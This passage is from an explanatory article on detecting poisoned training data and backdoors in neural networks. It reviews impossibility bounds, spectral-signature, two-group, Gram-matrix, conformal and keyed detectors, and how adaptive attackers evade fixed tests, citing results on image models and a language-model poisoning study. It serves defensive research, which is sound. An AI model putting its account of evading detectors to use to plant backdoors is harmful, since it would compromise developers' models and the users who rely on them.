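This changes the conclusion for Iris, whose 150 flowers seem to satisfy the published bound. With 10% poison, about 15 of the 150 examples come from a list of roughly 2,200 values, and the chance that some entry is drawn twice is at most about 5%, so no Type 2 detector can guarantee an average error below 47%. A Type 3 detector, which knows the list, would almost never be wrong, because it would find about 15 examples from the list in a poisoned set and usually none in a clean one.

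Pichler and colleagues extend the bound to detectors that must decide whether a single input carries a trigger. Let r be the probability that the model and the input are both clean or the probability that both are poisoned, whichever is smaller. If the data can take infinitely many values, a Type 2 detector can't guarantee an error below r, even though it also has the training set.

### How many examples are enough

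For finite k, Pichler and colleagues also prove that detection is possible with enough data. Their Type 2 detector calculates the TV distance between the observed shares and p, and reports poison if it is at least γ(1 − β)/2. It achieves an average error below a if

a > 2k · exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)²/k²).

Solving for N gives k² ln(2k/a)/(2γ²(1 − β)²). This grows with the square of k, whereas identity testing needs only on the order of √k/ε² examples, with ε = γ(1 − β). For Iris with a = 0.1, β = 0.001 and 10% poison, the different results give these numbers:

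| Result | Flowers |
|---|---|
| Published lower bound | 60 |
| Lower bound that allows for γ | 600 |
| Enough for an identity test, constants left out | 150,000 |
| Enough according to the published achievability bound | 4 × 10¹⁵ |

The published figure is so high because the proof requires every observed share to be within ε/k of its true probability. The errors in the shares usually add up to much less than this worst case allows. The same detector needs only on the order of k/ε² flowers, or about 220 million, and a test that counts coincidences needs far fewer.

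A gap remains between 600 and 150,000. The identity-testing formula covers every distribution at distance ε from p, including those that differ from p slightly at every value. When β is small, the poison must concentrate on values that are rare in clean data, which may make it easier to find. The lower bound for identity testing therefore doesn't necessarily apply to poisoned data.

### The link to out-of-distribution detection

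Pichler and colleagues' third theorem connects poison detection to OOD detection by treating a whole training set as one input. The familiar inputs are clean data sets of N examples, and the unfamiliar ones are poisoned data sets of the same size. OOD detection is PAC-learnable here if and only if a Type 1 detector can come arbitrarily close to the accuracy of the best Type 3 detector, and the number of clean examples it needs to do so has one limit that holds for every allowed pair of p and q.

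If this condition holds, a developer with enough clean examples can do almost as well as one who knows both distributions. But the theorem only translates one problem into another by matching their definitions. An OOD learner receives clean data sets and returns a rule for judging new ones, so it is already a Type 1 detector, and the best possible rule is the best Type 3 detector. The proof doesn't show that either problem has a solution, or how many clean examples a solution would take.

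Both fail in the Iris example. A Type 3 detector is nearly always right with 150 flowers, but even a Type 2 detector can't guarantee an error below 47%. By the theorem, OOD detection is therefore not PAC-learnable for data sets of that size if every pair with a TV distance of at least 0.999 is allowed. The obstacle is that the clean examples contain no information about the attacker's list, not that the share of unfamiliar inputs is unknown, since the fair coin fixes that share at one half.

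Both problems become solvable under stronger assumptions, for example if the clean distribution is one of a few known candidates and the developer knows which kind of poison would accompany each one.

### What the worst case includes

A guarantee for all allowed distributions must cover some very unrealistic ones. In the lower-bound proof for CIFAR-10, every possible arrangement of pixels is equally likely in the clean data, so a typical image looks like static. Real photographs have edges, surfaces and repeated shapes, and fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. The figure of 10³⁶⁹⁷ examples therefore doesn't measure how hard it is to notice poisoning in real photographs.

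The proof also doesn't require the poison to do any harm. The attacker's list is a random selection of values with no common trigger, and there is no reason to expect a model to learn a backdoor from it. Poison that works must contain some pattern that the training algorithm can learn, and a detector might detect that pattern too. The theorem leaves open whether requiring the attack to succeed would make detection possible.

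Pichler and colleagues illustrate the advantage of an informed attacker with a simpler example. Their data are 150 points in a plane, divided into two classes. The detector adjusts the points for their class, projects them onto one fixed direction, and uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the result with what clean data should produce. An attacker who knows the direction can alter points without changing this comparison. With half the points poisoned, the trained classifier's decisions changed substantially, but the test returned a p-value of 0.24.

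The example shows that a fixed test can fail against someone who knows the test, which is a weaker claim than the impossibility theorem. In the example, clean and poisoned points are about seven standard deviations apart along the perpendicular direction, so a detector that searched all directions would have easily noticed the poisoned points.

Pichler and colleagues conclude that a useful detector must assume something about the data or the attack, though they acknowledge that detectors work in particular settings. They also object that almost all the defences they reviewed had been tested only on backdoored models, with no false-alarm rate for clean ones, so a detector that labelled every model "poisoned" would get a perfect score.

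## Detectors of poisoned data that assume some structure

No detector can catch every kind of poison, but poison that plants a backdoor must contain a pattern that a model can learn. Practical detectors assume that this pattern also appears in the model's features, the numbers that one of a network's last layers computes from each input. Even a small photograph has thousands of colour values but may have only a few hundred features, and a detector that assumes poison shifts those features in a particular way has far less to search.

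### One direction in the features

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the single direction in which the features vary most:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, collect the features of all examples with that label and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction along which these centred features vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
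5. Remove the highest-scoring examples from each label, one and a half times as many as the attacker could have added, and train a new network on the rest.

Suppose 5% of the images labelled "bird" are really aeroplanes with a trigger, and their average features lie 11 standard deviations from those of real birds. Along the line between the two averages, real birds alone have a variance of 1, and mixing in the aeroplanes adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 11² ≈ 5.7. The images therefore vary most along that line, where the poisoned ones lie about ten of the real birds' standard deviations from the overall average.

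The method provably works if each group's variance is at most σ² in every direction and the groups' averages are at least σ√(6/γ) apart, where γ is the share of the label's examples that are poisoned. This distance is 11 standard deviations for γ = 5% and 77 for γ = 0.1%. If the distance is slightly larger, on the order of d log N/γ examples are enough, where d is the number of features and N is the number of examples with the label. The number needed no longer depends on how many images are possible, and it grows at the favourable rate of 1/γ, as it does for poison that never resembles clean data.

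Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per label. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label, about 0.5% or 1% of the whole training set. The method removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 main runs. The worst run left 57 of 250, but the retrained network gave the attacker's label to only 2% of triggered test images, down from 74%. The same calculation on raw pixels failed because ordinary variation between photographs hid the trigger. A network's features magnify the trigger because it reliably predicts the label.

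This method needs no clean reference set, but it doesn't test whether any data is poisoned. If the developer allows for up to 250 poisoned images, the method removes 375 images from each of the ten labels, or 3,750 in total, even if none are poisoned. At least 3,500 of the removed images are clean.

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to the training data of models that process computer code. The attacks in that study always succeeded, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

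### Two groups under one label

An attacker who knows how a detector works can often adapt the poison to evade it. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, found that several earlier detectors failed when poisoned images had features similar to clean ones, so they designed a test that also uses information from the other labels. They assume that an image's features are the sum of two parts. One depends on the image's class, and the other varies in the same way in every class, as different people's faces change in similar ways with pose and expression. A clean label then contains one group of images, and a poisoned label contains two groups with different averages. The test has five steps:

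1. Compute the features of the training set and of a small clean set.
2. Use the clean set to estimate how features vary within a class.
3. For each label, measure how well a single group fits the features.
4. Split the label's features into two groups, adjust the split until it stops changing, and measure the fit again.
5. Flag the label if the second group improves the fit much more than it does for a typical label.

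Suppose a single feature has a variance of 1 within a class. If a label's values are −1, 0, 1, 9, 10 and 11, their squared distances from the overall average add up to 154. Splitting them into two groups reduces the sum to 4, an improvement of 150. If the values are −1, −1, 0, 0, 1 and 1, the best split reduces the sum from 4 to 1, an improvement of only 3. Splitting improves even a clean label a little, so the last step compares labels with each other.

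The experiments covered traffic signs, faces and general objects. In the main experiments, the researchers tampered with 3% of the training images and used a clean set a tenth the size of the data. A clean set 0.3% the size of the data was still enough to identify the poisoned label. The test also worked when up to 17% of the images in each class of the clean set were poisoned.

Tang and colleagues compared their two-group test with two other methods. Activation clustering splits each label's features into two clusters without using the other labels. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that makes the network give every image the same label. The table shows the share of clean labels each method flagged when its cut-off was set to catch 99% of poisoned labels. The two-group test used 1,000 clean images.

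| Detector | Traffic signs, ordinary poison | Traffic signs, poison resembling clean images | CIFAR-10, ordinary poison | CIFAR-10, poison resembling clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-group test | 0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 90.6% | 0% | 47.8% |
| Neural Cleanse | 14.1% | 100% | 8.4% | 99.2% |

These rates are for the clean labels of networks that also had a poisoned label. The traffic-sign networks had 42 clean labels each, so a rate of 0.15% per label could cause false alarms in up to 6% of networks. Comparing labels also works only if most of them are clean. When the test judges incoming images one at a time, it needs about 50 triggered images before it becomes reliable.

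### Features that are active together

In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) question the assumptions behind the two-group test. The test models features with normal distributions, but about 60% of the features they examined failed a test of normality. The two groups' averages also become harder to tell apart when the trigger differs from image to image. Their detector, Beatrix, therefore uses a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of features is active in the same places.

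Suppose two features each give a reading at two places in an image. In a clean image both features read (2, 0), so multiplying the two readings at each place and adding the results gives 4. In a triggered image one feature reads (2, 0) and the other (0, 2), so the same calculation gives 0. Each feature's average reading is 1 in both images, so a detector that compares only averages could not tell the two images apart.

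Beatrix computes these sums for each image and repeats the calculation with higher powers of the readings, which give strong activations more weight. It learns the usual values for each class from a small clean set, then scores an incoming image by how far its values differ from these. To identify the labels an attacker has targeted, it uses a version of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which does not assume normality.

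For triggers that vary between images, Ma and colleagues report an F1 score of 91.1%, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier method. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of triggered images that the detector catches and the share of flagged images that are triggered. It depends heavily on how common triggered images are. A detector that catches 91.1% of triggered images and flags 8.9% of clean ones has an F1 of 91.1% if half the images are triggered. If only 1% are triggered, the same detector has an F1 of 17%, because most of the images it flags are clean.

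### Must effective poison be detectable?

The three detectors above assume that poisoning affects a network's features in particular ways. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) claim in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* that any effective attack is detectable, whatever its design. They use conformal p-values. The p-value for an input and a possible label is the share of examples in a data set that look at least as strange as the input does with that label. A network trained on the data set measures strangeness.

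Their definition of an effective attack compares p-values based on the clean data with p-values based on the poisoned data. For an input that carries the trigger, an attack is effective at level r if it meets three conditions:

- With the clean data, the attacker's label has a p-value below r and below that of the true label.
- With the poisoned data, the attacker's label has a p-value above r.
- With the poisoned data, every other label has a p-value of at most r.

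No label can then have a p-value above r with both data sets. The conformal separability test looks for exactly this. For each label it takes the smaller of the two p-values, and it flags the input if even the largest of these is at or below a threshold. A stop sign with a sticker might give these values:

| | "Stop" | "Speed limit" |
|---|---|---|
| p-value with clean data | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| p-value with poisoned data | 0.03 | 0.70 |
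| Smaller of the two | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The larger number in the last row is 0.03, so a test with a threshold of 0.05 flags the sign. Without the sticker, "stop" would have a high p-value with both data sets, and the test would not flag the sign.

If both data sets are clean and the input is exchangeable with the examples in each, the true label has a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time for each data set. The test therefore raises a false alarm at most 10% of the time. Esfandiari and colleagues assume that the two data sets are independent, which lowers the limit slightly to 9.75%. The detection guarantee follows almost directly from the definition of an effective attack, which requires the attack to produce the pattern that the test detects.

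The experiments are therefore more informative about real attacks. The researchers put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels, then tried the test on 500 triggered and 500 clean images that the networks had not seen. These are the results at a threshold of 0.05:

| Data set | Poisoned share | Attack success | Triggered images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
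| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 69% | 48% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 98% | 6.4% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Traffic signs | 0.002% | 1.5% | 99.7% | 0.16% |
| Traffic signs | 0.01% | 88% | 27.5% | 0.16% |
| Traffic signs | 1% | 100% | 1.7% | 0% |

The poisoned shares understate how many different images were poisoned, because the researchers chose new ones on every pass through the data. For CIFAR-10, 0.01% is five images per pass, but over 200 passes the network may have seen up to 1,000 different poisoned images.

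Not every successful attack meets the definition. With 0.01% poison in the traffic-sign data, the attack failed on about 12% of triggered images but the test missed 27.5%, so at least roughly 15% of triggered images both fooled the network and escaped the test. Some detections also had nothing to do with poisoning. On CIFAR-10, the test flagged 9.8% of patched images even when the training data contained no poison, presumably because the patch itself looked strange.

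Esfandiari and colleagues also tried a subtler attack, which makes small changes to some training images so that the network misclassifies one chosen, unaltered image. The attack succeeded in 35 of 100 trials. With a threshold of 0.15, the test missed 9% of attacks and raised false alarms 3% of the time.

The theorem is consistent with the impossibility of detecting arbitrary poison because it assumes much more. The developer needs both an input that carries the trigger and enough known-clean data to train a comparable network. The clean data might be an older copy of a source that someone may since have altered. The attack must also change the input's label in the way the definition requires. In the impossibility proof, the poison comes from a secret list of values and need not affect any model. If there are too few clean data to show that the attacker's label is wrong, the attack doesn't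 count as effective and the theorem doesn't apply. The researchers acknowledge they don't know how much clean data the test needs.

### Assumptions about the data or about the trigger

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj et al., 2023) argues that without assumptions about the data, no one can tell a backdoor from a natural feature. Suppose 1% of the photographs labelled "airliner" show a small magenta square. An attacker may have added it, or an airline may paint it on its planes. The training data are the same in both cases, and so is the rule a network learns from them.

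A detector therefore has to assume how backdoors differ from natural features. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. According to Esfandiari and colleagues, this assumption makes detection provably possible, but the exact method can take exponential time, so in practice the detector uses an approximation that lacks the guarantee. The assumption can also fail, since a natural feature may be stronger than the backdoor.

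*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano and colleagues, 2024) restricts the attacker instead. The attacker must plant a backdoor for a randomly chosen trigger, and the altered rule may differ from the original on only a small share *a* of ordinary inputs. The paper shows that a defender with unlimited computing power can recognise the trigger if *a* is well below 1/*v*, where *v* is the VC dimension of the class of rules.

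The rule "fever if the temperature exceeds t" has v = 1. To change its answer at one temperature, the attacker must move the threshold past that temperature, which also changes every answer in between. If a is 0.1%, the attacker can do this only for the 0.1% of temperatures nearest the threshold on each side, so a random trigger is usable at most 0.2% of the time, and a defender who calls every input safe is almost always right.

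With a million equally likely codes and every rule allowed, the VC dimension v is one million. The attacker can change the answer for any one code without changing the others. The altered rule looks like any other rule, so the defender can't tell which code is the trigger. Large neural networks can also have a very high VC dimension, so the guarantee may cover only backdoors that change an extremely small share of their ordinary answers. The guarantee also applies to a rule that the attacker has altered directly, so it doesn't give the number of training examples needed to notice poison.

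### Keeping part of the test secret

Another way to limit the attacker is to hide some details of the test. Cheng, Chu and colleagues (2020), in *Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests Protecting Machine Learning From Poisoning Attacks*, start with the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values from one sample tend to rank above values from the other. They drew a million clean values from a normal distribution centred on zero, and a million poisoned values that were all either −15 or 15. The samples have almost nothing in common, but the test gave a p-value of 0.99 because about half the poisoned values rank below the clean ones and half above.

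Their keyed test applies the same secret, randomly chosen polynomial to both samples before comparing them. If the polynomial is x², for example, every poisoned value becomes 225 and ranks above nearly all the clean ones. The test repeats this with several polynomials and combines the p-values. In simulations with samples of 50 values and nine polynomials of degree at most 4, the combined p-values stayed close to zero for poisoned data.

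Cheng and colleagues note that not every polynomial helps. An odd one such as x³ leaves very large positive and negative values at opposite ends, so the attack still works. Combining the nine p-values also needs care, because they all come from the same data. Cheng and colleagues use Stouffer's method, whose simplest version treats the p-values as independent. If all nine were identical, a test meant to raise false alarms 5% of the time would raise them about 29% of the time. A permutation test on the combined statistic would correct this.

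The simulations don't show how much the secrecy contributes. The attacker designed the poison to fool the ordinary Mann–Whitney test, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which has no secret part, would also detect it easily. Secrecy should help more against an attacker who studies the defence, such as the one who fooled Pichler and colleagues' detector by learning the direction it used. But an attacker who can repeatedly submit data and see whether the model changes may still work out what the test accepts.

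### Stronger attacks and false alarms on clean models

An attacker who uses more poison usually gets a more reliable backdoor, but also makes it easier to find. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) measured this trade-off by training poisoned and clean models and testing whether a detector could tell them apart. The detector first repairs a copy of the model using a small set of trusted images. It then searches for a trigger that works on the original model but not on the repaired copy.

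They report detection as an AUC, here the probability that a poisoned model gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. For a small visible patch with changed labels, they found:

| Data set | Poisoned images | Attack success | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

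On CIFAR-10, five poisoned images were enough to create a fairly effective backdoor that the detector could hardly find, but such a weak backdoor is easier to repair. Using trusted images equal to 1% of the training set, Lukas and Kerschbaum reduced the success rate of all six attacks in their main CIFAR-10 comparison to 4% or less, while lowering accuracy by at most two percentage points. Across their experiments, they found no data-poisoning attack that both escaped detection and survived repair, though an attacker who controlled the training process could largely achieve both. The ImageNet figures are imprecise because they trained only three models for each setting.

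A comparison like this needs clean models, but almost all the evaluations that Pichler and colleagues reviewed left them out. Even the two-group test's low false-alarm rates came from clean labels inside poisoned networks. An AUC takes clean models into account, but a developer can't tell from it how many false alarms to expect at a particular cut-off.

The number of clean cases also limits how precisely a test can measure the false-alarm rate. If a detector raises no false alarms on 500 clean images, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.6%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, it would raise 300 false alarms on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. On the 7.1 million documents used to train the smallest model in the 250-document study, it would raise about 43,000, compared with 250 poisoned documents. Language-model training text is also harder to check with spectral signatures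 or the two-group test, because both compare examples that share a label, and ordinary web text has no labels.
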